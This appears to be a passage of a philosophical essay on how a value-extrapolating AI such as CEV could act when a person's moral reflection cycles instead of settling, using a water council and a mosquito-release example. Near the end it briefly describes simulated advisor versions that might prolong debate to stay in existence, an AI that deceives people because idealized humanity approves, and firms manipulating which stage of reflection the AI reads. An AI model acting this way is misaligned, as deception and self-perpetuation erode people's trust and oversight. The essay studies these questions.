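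A lottery would give A, B and C a one in three chance each. Future people would get 0.5 of the water on average, but the council would always carry out one of the councillor's actual positions, so the lottery works even when a halfway policy would be useless or impossible. The doctor could also draw lots among her three policies for the scarce drug, which can't be averaged because they aren't numbers. But the councillor doesn't endorse the lottery at any stage either. At A, for instance, she would rather have A for certain.

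To model a bargain, we can give each position a representative. If the representatives can't agree, they draw lots, and each one's chance of winning is the share of time she spends at his position. Suppose the council must also decide whether to open a forest to loggers, which she opposes at A and supports at B and C. A's representative thinks the water matters nine times as much as the forest, and the other two think the reverse. We can ignore their dispute about farms and households. Drawing lots would give A's representative a third of what he wants on average, and each of the others two thirds. If they instead let A's representative decide how much water to leave and the other two decide about the forest, each gets nine tenths of what he wants.

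Under this bargain, future people receive 0.9 of the water and the loggers get the forest. With the same shares of time, the compromise leaves 0.5 of the water and the lottery leaves either 0.9 or 0.3. Anyone who tells a machine to act on the average has to choose among these three methods, all of which depend on the assumption that time is the right way to set the shares.

### Why should time count?

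Suppose she spends eight stages in ten at A and one each at B and C. Her average rises to

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.78.

More than a quarter of the reserve depends on this change, though her positions and her reasons for leaving them may be the same as before. If her revision step is fixed, the eight stages at A must differ in some way other than her verdict, because a state that the step left completely unchanged would be an equilibrium. Perhaps she examines one of eight objections to A at each stage and gives up A after the eighth. A then gets most of the weight because the case against it is long. If we treated all eight objections as one stage, the average would go back to 0.5. If we also treated B and C as one stage, because they leave the same amount for future people, it would be 0.6. We could measure in hours instead and get yet another answer.

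She might stay longer at A for a more respectable reason. Suppose she has one chance in eight of finding a good reason to leave A each time she reviews it, but always gives up B and C at the first review. On average she stays eight stages at A and one each at B and C, which again gives 0.78. The time she spends at A then reflects how well it stands up to scrutiny. A moral realist could treat that as some evidence for A. An idealizing subjectivist could give A extra weight if the woman herself thinks, at every stage, that views she finds hard to give up deserve it. She would still have to decide what counts as one review, and a machine that chose which arguments to show her could lengthen her stay at any position.

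### When the average is an equilibrium

Sometimes the average has a merit that doesn't depend on how we count stages. The overreacting woman who alternates between giving 2% and 8% averages 5%, which is also the only figure she wouldn't revise. Her revision step has the linear form *F*(*x*) = *cx* + *d*, so applying it to an average gives the same result as applying it to each number and then averaging. In a cycle, the step only reorders the positions, so it leaves their average unchanged.

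Other steps don't have this property. If her step were *F*(*x*) = 10/*x*, she could alternate between 2% and 5%, which average 3.5%. But she would move from 3.5% to about 2.9%, and her equilibrium is about 3.2%.

Game theorists have found a much larger class of cases in which choices keep changing while their averages approach an equilibrium. In fictitious play, two people play the same game repeatedly. Before each round, each player works out how often the other has chosen each option so far, assumes those frequencies will continue, and picks the best reply. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Brown proposed this in 1949 as an algorithm for computing equilibria of zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that in every two-player zero-sum game the players' average payoffs approach the value of the game,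 which is what each can expect at equilibrium. The frequencies of their choices also approach the set of equilibria.

Take Matching Pennies again, where the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal chances. Suppose Ann is the player who wants the coins to match, both players start with heads, and a player who finds the two options equally good repeats the last choice. Ann then plays longer and longer runs of heads and tails:

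| Rounds played | Ann's latest run | Her share of heads so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 heads | 100% |
| 13 | 10 tails | 23% |
| 31 | 18 heads | 68% |
| 57 | 26 tails | 37% |
| 91 | 34 heads | 60% |
| 133 | 42 tails | 41% |
| 10,303 | 402 heads | 51% |

Her share of heads settles even though her choices never do. From the third run onwards, each run is only eight rounds longer than the one before, so successive runs make up a shrinking part of the whole record.

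A person could reflect in a similar way by playing both parts. As an advocate she chooses between two policies, and as a critic she prepares an objection to one of them. The critic wins if the objection is to the policy the advocate chose, and otherwise the advocate wins. If she bases each choice on the whole record so far, she will keep switching policies, but the share of her choices that goes to each will approach one half. Unlike either policy alone, a lottery with equal chances gives the critic no advantage from preparing one objection rather than the other. This is the best case for averaging, because the average is justified by being an equilibrium, and the time she spends on each policy is only a way of finding it.

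The case has limits even in zero-sum games. If there are many equilibria, the frequencies may approach the set of equilibria without settling on any one. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, describes a game in which a player is at equilibrium if she takes a given action in anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of rounds. Moon proves that in games of this kind, if she starts with no record of past play, her running share can never converge to a single figure, however she breaks ties. This may not matter much, since every figure in the range is an equilibrium.

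Convergence can also be slow. In the example above, the distance from one half shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at about this rate in every zero-sum game, but *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) showed that it doesn't.

### Averages that never settle

Moral considerations are seldom in a zero-sum contest, and without that condition the averages may not converge at all. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game, a variation on rock-paper-scissors, in which one player's gain isn't always the other's loss. It has a single equilibrium, and in the version below each player chooses the three options with equal probability. But from Shapley's starting point, fictitious play goes round in runs that grow exponentially. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) simulated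 100,000 rounds and found these shares:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Player 1 | 31.0% | 59.8% | 9.2% |
| Player 2 | 72.9% | 23.5% | 3.6% |

More rounds don't help, because the latest run always makes up a large part of the record. According to the paper, random starting points solve the problem. If so, whether a person's averages reached an equilibrium would depend on where her reflection started.

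The same effect can occur without a game. Suppose the councillor alternates between leaving 0.9 and leaving 0.3, starting with 0.9, and each phase lasts twice as long as the one before (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 stages and so on). This might happen because she needs more and more new evidence to outweigh what she has already collected.

| Stages so far | Share of time on 0.9 | Running average |
|---|---|---|
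| 3 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 31 | 21/31 | 0.71 |
| 63 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 127 | 85/127 | 0.70 |

The share keeps swinging between one third and about two thirds, so she has no time average. Moon constructs a similar case with two options that are always equally good. A tie-breaking rule whose only memory is which option the player currently favours can keep the share swinging between any two levels we choose.

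A true cycle can't do this, because every repetition takes the same number of steps. The councillor's verdicts repeat, but her full state doesn't, since it includes the evidence she has collected. A machine that recorded only her verdicts might classify them as a cycle and act on an average of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on when it stopped.

### Death in Damascus

The decision theorists Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius have defended something like an average for a person whose own leanings give her reasons to change her mind. The standard example comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." He flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death uses an appointment book based on reliable predictions made weeks earlier, and a person dies if and only if the book correctly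 names the city he will be in.

Suppose the man knows this and thinks the predictions are right nine times in ten. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let *x* be his confidence that he will go to Aleppo. His confidence that the book names Aleppo is then

0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*) = 0.1 + 0.8*x*.

He can't change what is in the book, so he asks how well each option would turn out given what he now believes about it. If *x* is his probability of going to Aleppo, going is worth 0.9 − 0.8*x* and staying in Damascus is worth 0.1 + 0.8*x*. If he is sure he will stay, going is worth 0.9 and staying 0.1. If he is sure he will go, the values are reversed. If he becomes certain of each new plan as soon as it looks better, he will go back and forth forever.

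Skyrms suggested that the man should change his confidence gradually, raising it only for acts that look better than his present prospects. If he starts at 0.1 and repeatedly adds to *x* the difference between the value of going and the value of staying, his confidence moves to 0.74, 0.36, 0.59 and 0.45, and approaches 0.5. At that point both cities are worth 0.5, and he has no reason to lean further either way. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) explains that a man who adjusts continuously will always reach this equilibrium, while one who moves in separate steps may oscillate unless the steps become small enough. The woman's charitable giving similarly settled only once she moved halfway.

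Arntzenius (2008) goes further in *No Regrets*. He thinks an ideally rational person would be in deliberational equilibrium all along, and that the story about gradual change only helps us see that such a state exists. The man would then be 50% confident that he will go to Aleppo. He would thus avoid firmly choosing either city, a decision he can foresee regretting.

Here the equilibrium equals the time average of the man who goes back and forth, because the two cities are exactly alike. Suppose the camel ride makes going to Aleppo worth 0.1 less, so that the two options are equally good when *x* is about 0.44. A man who always becomes certain of whichever option looks better still spends half his stages on each city. His time average is therefore 0.5, at which he would rather stay. If he instead set *x* to the share of his past stages at which he favoured Aleppo, as in fictitious play, that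 share would approach 0.44. So averaging a finished cycle can give a different answer from revising at each stage in response to the average so far.

The more basic objection is that a mixed state of mind doesn't settle which city the man should be in tomorrow. On Arntzenius's view, he has only degrees of confidence about what he will do, not a decision to toss a coin. *Dicing with death* points out that if deliberation can end in indecision, something other than deliberation must break the tie. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz wants a theory to connect people's beliefs and desires to their behaviour, and to provide instructions for building an ideal agent. Those instructions would be incomplete if they gave the agent only a degree of confidence about what it will do.

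Armendt says the man can pick either option, because they are equally good at equilibrium. Armendt also thinks he may act before he reaches equilibrium, using whatever he believes when he runs out of time. This is sensible advice for someone who has to leave tonight, but it helps an idealizing subjectivist less, because ideal reflection has no deadline. If she concludes that either option will do, her theory doesn't determine which one is right. The tie also breaks as soon as the man notices that he has picked Aleppo, because he then has a reason to prefer Damascus.

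Schwarz adds that the equilibrium may disappear if Death can predict how indecision will end. Suppose Death is right 60% of the time about firm choices and 100% of the time about choices that come from indecision. A firm choice then gives the man a 40% chance of survival and indecision gives him none, yet after either firm choice he will think the other city would have been better. A commenter on the post replied that indecision shouldn't count as one of his options, because the theory would otherwise both require and forbid it. Schwarz agreed that it isn't a further option, but insisted that a theory recommending it must consider its bad effects. He isn't sure what to say about such cases. Perhaps every choice is irrational, or the theory gives no answer, or it is indeterminate which choices are permissible, or people need a backup rule. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*,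 objects that in many cases this kind of solution calculates expected utility incorrectly.

An equilibrium can also be much worse than a cycle. In another of Schwarz's examples, a god called Dionysos has probably predicted whether a man will go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. If Dionysos predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will meet the man there for a somewhat unpleasant orgy, worth −1, which the man can avoid by going to the other of those two cities. If he predicted Homs, he will fill Aleppo and Damascus with poison gas, making them worth −25. Another god will torture anyone who goes to Homs, so Homs is worth −20 if Dionysos predicted it.

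Homs is a stable choice, because a man who decides to go there will expect gas in the other cities. Neither Aleppo nor Damascus is stable, but if Dionysos expects the man to choose between them, the man will lose at most 1. Schwarz suggests first comparing Homs with "Aleppo or Damascus" as a single option, and then choosing between those two cities. He isn't certain this is right, but it would let someone prefer a pair of unstable options to a terrible stable one. They could then choose within the pair by lottery.

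### Averaging yes and no

The averages so far have been of amounts and degrees of confidence. If a machine instead accepts each claim that a person accepts for most of the cycle, it can contradict itself even though she is consistent in every phase. List and Pettit (2002) discuss the same problem for groups in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, with three people in place of three phases.

Let *p* be "future people have a right to some of the water" and *q* be "rationing would protect that right". The councillor goes through three phases of equal length:

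| Phase | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Most of the time | yes | yes | no |

She is consistent in every phase, but a machine that followed the bottom row would accept that future people have the right and that rationing would protect it, yet deny that both are true.

List and Pettit prove that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. They consider methods that accept every possible combination of consistent and complete individual sets of judgments, give all individuals equal influence, and treat all propositions in the same way. No such method can guarantee a collective set that is complete, consistent and includes everything it implies. The same holds if we replace the individuals with stages of reflection, so no method of this kind that gives each stage equal influence can guarantee such a set.

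The machine could avoid the inconsistency by giving some judgments priority. If it decides *p* and *q* by majority and derives the rest from them, it accepts "*p* and *q*". If it instead gives priority to the majority's rejection of "*p* and *q*", it has to give up *p* or *q*. List and Pettit note that people often disagree about which propositions are the premises and which are the conclusions, and the councillor may change her mind about this from phase to phase.

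The machine could also require more than a simple majority. List and Pettit report that, with *k* questions, its judgments will always be consistent if it accepts only those that hold in more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the cases. For the three questions here, the threshold is two thirds. She accepts *p*, *q* and the denial of "*p* and *q*" for exactly two thirds of the time each, so the machine accepts nothing. With twenty questions, it could accept only what she believes more than 95% of the time, which is nearly as strict as accepting only what she believes at every position in the cycle.

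There is an exception for people whose changes of mind follow a single dimension. Suppose we can line up a person's stages from left to right so that, on every question, all the stages with one answer are to the left of all those with the other. If the number of stages is odd, the majority view on every question is the view the person holds at the middle stage, which is consistent. Her three phases don't fit this pattern in any order.

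List and Pettit set aside degrees of confidence, which are easier to average, as a separate problem. The councillor accepts *p* for two thirds of the time, *q* for two thirds and both for one third. These figures are consistent as degrees of confidence, and the contradiction appears only when the machine turns each into a yes or no. But the machine still has to decide whether to ration water when its confidence in the case for rationing is one third. That seems to depend on how bad it would be to ration wrongly and how bad it would be not to ration if future people had a right to the water.

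### Averaging how much things matter

This raises a problem even when the machine has her exact score for how good or bad each policy is at every stage. Suppose the three positions again take equal time, and the machine averages her scores instead of the amounts of water. At A she gives a 10 to leaving 0.9 of the water and a 0 to leaving 0.3. At B and C she gives them a 0 and a 4, if we again ignore the question of farms and households. The average scores are about 3.3 for leaving 0.9 and 2.7 for leaving 0.3, so the council should leave 0.9.

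But her scores have no natural unit. If we double her scores at B and C, she makes the same choices there, including choices between lotteries. Yet the average for leaving 0.3 rises to about 5.3, so by this method the council should now leave 0.3. This is like averaging Celsius and Fahrenheit readings, except that nobody has a formula for converting between her scales.

We could rescale her scores at each position so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Leaving 0.9 then averages one third and leaving 0.3 averages two thirds, so the council should leave 0.3. Suppose someone points out that the council could also leave all the water. At A she thinks this is no better than leaving 0.3. At B and C she thinks it would be a disaster and scores it −36, compared with 0 for leaving 0.9 and 4 for leaving 0.3. After rescaling, leaving 0.9 gets 0.9 at B and C because it is so much better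 than leaving all the water. Its average rises to about 0.93, while the average for leaving 0.3 is still about 0.67. Adding an option she would never choose has therefore changed what the council should do from leaving 0.3 to leaving 0.9.

Neither a compromise in units of water nor a lottery based on time needs a common scale of value, but both ignore how much is at stake at each position. The representatives in the bargain did take the stakes into account, and each needed only to compare the water with the forest by his own standards.

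Since the positions all belong to one person, she may be able to compare them better than strangers could compare theirs. She might remember how strongly she felt about present people's needs at B and compare that with how she feels about future people at A. But her comparison may change as she moves through the cycle. At A, she might see her concern at B as a fuss over watered lawns and give it half the weight she would give it at B.

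## How a value extrapolation could act when reflection does not settle

When a person's reflection never settles, an AI could act on a limit, an attractor or a cycle average. It also needs rules for when to act cautiously or not at all, which coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) includes.

### Yudkowsky's rules for an unclear volition

Besides spread (unpredictability) and muddle (self-contradiction), Yudkowsky measures a volition's distance, roughly how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. Distance is short if she would readily agree after hearing the explanation, medium if she would need a long education to see the point, and long if she would find the volition incomprehensible.

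All three reduce the volition's influence on the AI, but they weaken "do this" faster than "don't do that". Suppose it is 80% likely that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake today, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The AI would also need less agreement among people to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer everyone into a narrow range. The strength and clarity of preferences matter as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might block a weak and muddled preference of 60%.

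The AI should leave people's options open where they have yet to decide. If spread and muddle become too great, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess, so that the attempt fails visibly and does no harm.

Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky withdraws some of these rules from the initial design. He had been confusing a procedure for finding out what people want with a world they might like to live in, and he now thinks the rules about agreement and influence belong to the second. Including them at the start could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace, because any large improvement would need almost everyone's support. A rule requiring compromise is especially hard to remove if its removal also requires compromise. He suggests that the initial design might have to let a sufficiently strong win rewrite it entirely. But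 he keeps the ban on guessing. In the paper's closing Q&A, he accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, and says that an AI must not force an answer out of a method that has failed to give one.

The power to rewrite the design is risky if people's views cycle. They might adopt a new design at a stage when they favoured it, and if nobody could then change it, it would stay in force at every later stage.

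### How to class a predictable cycle

Suppose one species of mosquito spreads a disease that kills 1,000 people a year in some country. An AI that acts for the health minister can hand out bed nets, which would reduce the deaths to 600 a year. It could also release altered mosquitoes that would breed with the wild ones until the species died out, and the disease with it. The AI predicts that the minister would want the nets at every stage of her reflection, but would change her mind about the release in laps of five stages, forever:

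| Stage of the lap | Her view of the release | What persuades her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | for | It would save 600 more lives a year |
| 2 | for | Other insects would replace the mosquito in the food chain |
| 3 | for | Better nets would not save as many people |
| 4 | against | People have no right to wipe out a species |
| 5 | against | A species can matter even if nobody would miss it |

Her volition has no spread, because the AI can predict her view at any stage. But an AI that knew the order of the stages and not how fast she reflects might mistake the cycle for spread. It would estimate a 60% chance that she would favour the release next Tuesday, and might wait for better information. From that information it would learn when she would favour the release, but not whether to go ahead.

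She doesn't contradict herself at any one stage either. But if the AI releases the mosquitoes, she will object at stage 4, and if it doesn't, she will object at stage 1. She resembles the woman who wanted a banana only if she didn't get one, except that the minister's reflection follows the same course whatever the AI does. Muddle seems the best description, but the AI has to examine the whole cycle to find it. An AI that checked one stage at a time would find a clear, consistent and predictable volition at each, and could act on any of them with full confidence.

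Distance is harder to apply. At stage 6 the minister holds the same view she held at stage 1, so she could easily explain it to her earlier self. But Yudkowsky also says that an AI that extrapolates repeatedly should keep track of the increasing distance. If every stage adds distance, her view at stage 6 is more distant than the identical view at stage 1 and should have less influence. The AI would then give most weight to her first pass through the cycle, which has no effect on a limit or a cycle average.

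The AI will leave the mosquitoes alone if it treats her volition as muddled and listens more carefully for "don't" than for "do", or if it keeps her options open. Both rules give her what she wants at stages 4 and 5, while 600 people a year die whom she would have saved at stages 1 to 3. Those deaths are as irreversible as the extinction of the species would be. This kind of caution makes most sense when doing nothing leaves things roughly as they were.

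### Keeping options open and standing down

Yudkowsky says that when extrapolation leads to several attractors, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". A satisficing option is good enough, even if it isn't the best. The advice suits people who could still settle at any of several attractors and will eventually choose one. The minister has only one attractor, her cycle, and waiting won't get her out of it.

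The AI might still find the minister better options. It could freeze some of the mosquito's eggs before the release, if it knew how to revive them, or look for a vaccine that would make the release unnecessary. If a vaccine is five years away, about 3,000 people will die while she waits for it, but she will then no longer have to choose. If no new option is coming, 600 people will die each year she waits, and she will get no closer to a decision.

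The AI also needs to know what counts as good enough. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that most plausible moral views are fussy about what a nearly ideal future requires. If so, a future that the minister could tolerate at every stage might fall far short of what she would want at any of them. Yudkowsky can accept this because he expects people to want only emergency help from CEV and to do the rest themselves. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill, a philosopher, likewise recommends aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a nearly ideal future. But if society's reflection never settled, viatopia might have to last forever, and people would then have to ask whether it was a good place to stay.

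In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard thinks CEV would probably fail to converge, because the AI can only predict a range of possible futures and there may be no single volition that fits them all. If the AI then stands down, nothing prevents others from building a superintelligence by a different method. Hibbard also reads Yudkowsky as advising people to ignore the politics of AI, and concludes that CEV would have no real effect on the future.

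The argument about prediction overlooks that an AI could be unsure about most of what people would want and still be confident that nearly all of them would want to survive. Yudkowsky suggests that even an extrapolation without much detail could justify emergency measures to protect survival, though he concedes that enough spread would rule out even those. Hibbard's point about standing down is harder to answer, and it is more serious if, as Yudkowsky expects, a careless AI project would kill everyone. Shutting down is safe only if nobody else is about to build something worse. If an AI shut down because it couldn't tell whether people wanted it to stop a dangerous rival, the rival would go ahead.

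Hibbard also objects to the idea of a "final" state. History might converge on one, but he thinks a safe design shouldn't depend on that, and he prefers an AI that keeps interacting with people. Continued interaction would work well for the bed nets, because the AI could hand out more one month and fewer the next. But if the AI simply followed the minister's current view, it would release the mosquitoes the first time she favoured doing so, and later interaction couldn't restore the species.

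### One irreversible choice under different rules

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2012) discusses a similar difficulty, which the philosopher David Sobel called "too many voices". A person's idealized selves at different times may give conflicting advice, and it seems arbitrary to follow the advice from one moment, such as time *t* + 387. Stage 387 of the minister's reflection is the second stage of a lap, so an AI that consulted her then would release the mosquitoes, but at stage 389 it would not.

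Under the limit, the AI acts only on her eventually stable judgments, which include neither "release them" nor "don't release them". They include her support for bed nets, unless she keeps lapsing, as the doctor does towards the auction. Suppose she keeps turning against the nets because she worries that people will fish with them and harm the fish, but dismisses the worry at the next review each time. The limit then no longer supports the nets, but the attractor still does if we treat the worry as a slip.

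Neither the limit nor the attractor determines whether the AI should release the mosquitoes, so the outcome depends on its default. If it does only what she supports throughout, it does not release them, but if it avoids only what she opposes throughout, it may.

Three of the five stages in the cycle favour releasing the altered mosquitoes. An AI that followed the majority would release them, while one that used a lottery would release them with a probability of 60%. A compromise is impossible because the mosquitoes either wipe out the species or fail to.

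| Rule | What the AI may do | Main risk | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Hand out nets, if her support never lapses again; the default decides the release | One recurring slip cancels a judgment she almost always holds | Revive a brief doubt again and again |
| Attractor | Hand out nets; the default decides the release | Someone has to decide which changes of mind are slips | Have inconvenient changes classed as slips |
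| Cycle average | Hand out nets and release the mosquitoes, or draw lots | It may destroy a species that she defends at two stages in five | Lengthen her stay at one view |
| Reading at one moment | Hand out nets; release the mosquitoes at stage 387 but not at 389 | The outcome is an accident of timing | Choose or delay the moment |
| Waiting for her to settle | Hand out nets only | 600 people die every year without end | Keep giving her reasons to reconsider |

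A firm that sells bed nets would lose business if the species died out. If the AI follows the majority of stages, the firm could show the minister two more arguments against the release just after stage 5. These need not be better than the arguments she already accepts, as long as each takes one stage to examine. She would then support the release at only three of seven stages, about 43%, and it would lose its majority. If the AI consults her at stage 387, the firm only has to delay the consultation by two stages. Choosing the stage at random would stop the firm from gaining by delay, but it would amount to the 60% lottery, and the firm could still change the odds by lengthening her opposition.

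These tricks don't work against the limit or the attractor, because neither depends on how long she holds a view. But a rival firm that sells insecticide could use the limit against the nets by ensuring her worry about the fish keeps coming back. If the AI used the attractor, the rival would also need to get the worry treated as part of her reflection.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a more drastic danger. Some ideas, which they compare to black holes, might be so contagious that anyone who considers them will probably adopt them and never be able to give them up. If someone got the minister to consider such an idea, her reflection might settle on it. The limit, the attractor and the long-run average would then all include the idea, but a reading taken before she encountered it would not.

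*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes a parliament in which simulated versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, vote and trade with one another. The AI then doesn't have to rely on any one version, but someone has to choose the members. If most of the lives a person could lead would drive her mad, a randomly selected parliament might consist mostly of mad versions of her. A commenter adds that the members might prolong the debate to stay in existence, or vote for whatever would make the real person most like themselves.

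### Asking her to choose the rule

The AI is supposed to act on the minister's values, so it could let her choose between the rules, but her choice would cycle along with her opinion of the release. This is because people judge a rule partly by the answers it gives. At stages 1 to 3, she thinks the AI should release the mosquitoes, so she favours following the majority of stages. At stages 4 and 5, she favours acting only on judgments that never change, because the AI would then not release them.

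If the AI uses the majority of stages to settle which rule she prefers, the result is majority rule itself, by three stages to two. If it uses the limit, it gets no answer, because neither rule has her lasting support. The first result does little to support majority rule, since it holds only because she spends more time in favour of the release. With the net firm's two extra arguments, the majority of stages would favour the limit, and applying the limit would then give no answer, because neither rule would have her lasting support.

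The AI could ask her how to choose between rules, and then how to choose between ways of choosing, but her answers might not settle at any of these levels either. They could still agree on something. For example, she might hold at every stage that no minister should wipe out a species without a public vote. The AI could then hold the vote, even though her view of the release kept changing. Whether the questions about rules end somewhere depends on her, so it is worth checking.

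Yudkowsky points out that we can't define "wiser" by asking what we would mean by it if we were wiser, because a circular question has no answer. We can instead ask what we would mean by it if we knew more and thought faster, then put the question to that wiser self, and continue until the answers reach a steady state. The definition is then no longer circular, but the answers may still cycle and never settle.

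When different people's volitions don't agree, he would let the AI make a small number of further attempts, which the programmers would limit so that the search always ends. The AI could extrapolate further or try a second order of evaluation, and if neither produced agreement, it would give up. But if people's views go in cycles, the AI may mistake a coincidence for agreement. Suppose the finance minister favours the release at odd-numbered stages and opposes it at even-numbered ones. Both ministers favour it at stage 1 and oppose it at stage 4, so an AI that starts looking at stage 1 will find agreement for the release, and one that starts at stage 4 will find agreement against it. In each case, the ministers disagree at the next stage.

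Yudkowsky includes some protection against this. The procedure must not force agreement where people disagree, and a "Last Judge" checks that the answer makes sense. The AI could also require any agreement to survive further extrapolation, and would then find that the ministers have no lasting agreement about the release.

A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests extrapolating a person's volition only once and acting on the result, so that the AI doesn't endlessly consult its own output. The AI still has to decide at which stage to stop the extrapolation.

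### Whether to bet on convergence

A person can also hope the problem will disappear. If the minister understood the suffering of the sick and the value of a species more fully, perhaps she would stop cycling and every careful way of reflecting would lead her to the same answer.

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to doubt that different people would converge. People agree about health and wealth today partly because these help with almost any goal. But with enough technology, a life designed for as much pleasure as possible might look very different from one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. They compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot, who are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Superintelligent advisors would correct people's factual and logical mistakes. But if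 there are no objective moral facts, people would still have to decide which experiences were best, how to weigh one good against another, and how much to trust their intuitions over a simpler theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason to expect everyone to decide these things in the same way.

This argument is philosophical, not empirical, and it concerns disagreement between people, each of whom might settle on her own view. It bears on a single person's reflection if she can keep changing how she weighs goods or how far she trusts her intuitions. In that case, the facts and logic need not stop her from revising her view again.

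The essay's fallback is trade. For example, people with common-sense values could have the Milky Way, and utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, could have the other galaxies. Each group might get nearly everything it wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that threats could spoil such bargains. A bargain is also harder to arrange in the minister's case, because the species either survives or doesn't. A trade between her views at different stages would be possible only if something else were at stake, such as how much money to spend on other endangered species.

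She might instead tolerate some indeterminacy. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, yet some people are clearly bald. Her values might likewise be clear on many questions even if reflection never settles them all. Every version of her wants to hand out nets, and none wants to poison the rivers. Such agreement is enough for many decisions. It helps much less with the release, because at every stage she thinks one answer is right and the other is a serious mistake.

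Some recent proposals do not rely on an endpoint. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent end, and targets the changing goals of many different people and organisations. *Position* (2026) argues that any AI should meet a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and obedience to predictable rules, whatever the result of an extrapolation. An AI that met this standard would not deceive people even if idealized humanity approved of some well-meant deception, whereas an AI that followed CEV would. In the minister's case, the standard would require an honest estimate of the deaths and the ecological damage. But an AI could meet the standard whether it released the mosquitoes or left them alone.

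One argument for betting on convergence, even if it is unlikely, relies on a step that fails for people who already care deeply about something. If good ways of reflecting converge, the argument goes, a person who acts on her present convictions may miss the right answer. If they don't, no answer is better than any other, so she loses nothing by following her reflection. But a man who has spent his life protecting endangered species would lose a great deal, by his own standards, if an arbitrary course of reflection made him indifferent to them.

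Suppose someone thinks following his reflection would be worth 10 if good procedures converge and 1 if they don't, while acting on his convictions would be worth 6 either way. If *p* is the probability of convergence, following his reflection has an expected value of 10*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*. This exceeds 6 only if *p* is above 5/9, or about 56%. If he had no firm convictions and acting on his present views were worth only 1, he should follow his reflection however unlikely convergence was. People don't have such exact numbers, but the more someone already cares about, the more he risks by deferring to his reflection.

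The minister could also stop looking for an answer in her future reflection and simply decide. Yudkowsky similarly doubts that there is a grand theory that would settle humanity's moral questions, and thinks people will have to answer them by making decisions. They can't get the answers from their volitions if asking their volitions is "the only answering procedure" they know. A value extrapolation can't make this kind of decision for her. It can predict what she would decide, but the prediction depends on the stage of reflection at which she is assumed to decide.

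She can make her decision knowing the whole cycle, including the objections she will raise later, and can take responsibility for it, even though it may look to an observer like a reading at an arbitrary moment. Her decision may also give her a new reason to stop changing her mind. For example, if she promises the families of the sick that she will release the mosquitoes, she may give that promise some weight when she next thinks about the species. If the promise weighs enough, her cycle ends; otherwise, she will regret the decision at stage 4.

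It is unclear how many people would want to bind themselves permanently. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* thinks it would be strange to lock in one's current values, and that most people wouldn't do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would see no sense in open-ended moral reflection, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their idealized selves alien. Neither source offers survey evidence. The minister might neither want to bind herself nor trust her idealized self, but if she releases the mosquitoes, she can't undo it even if she later changes her mind.
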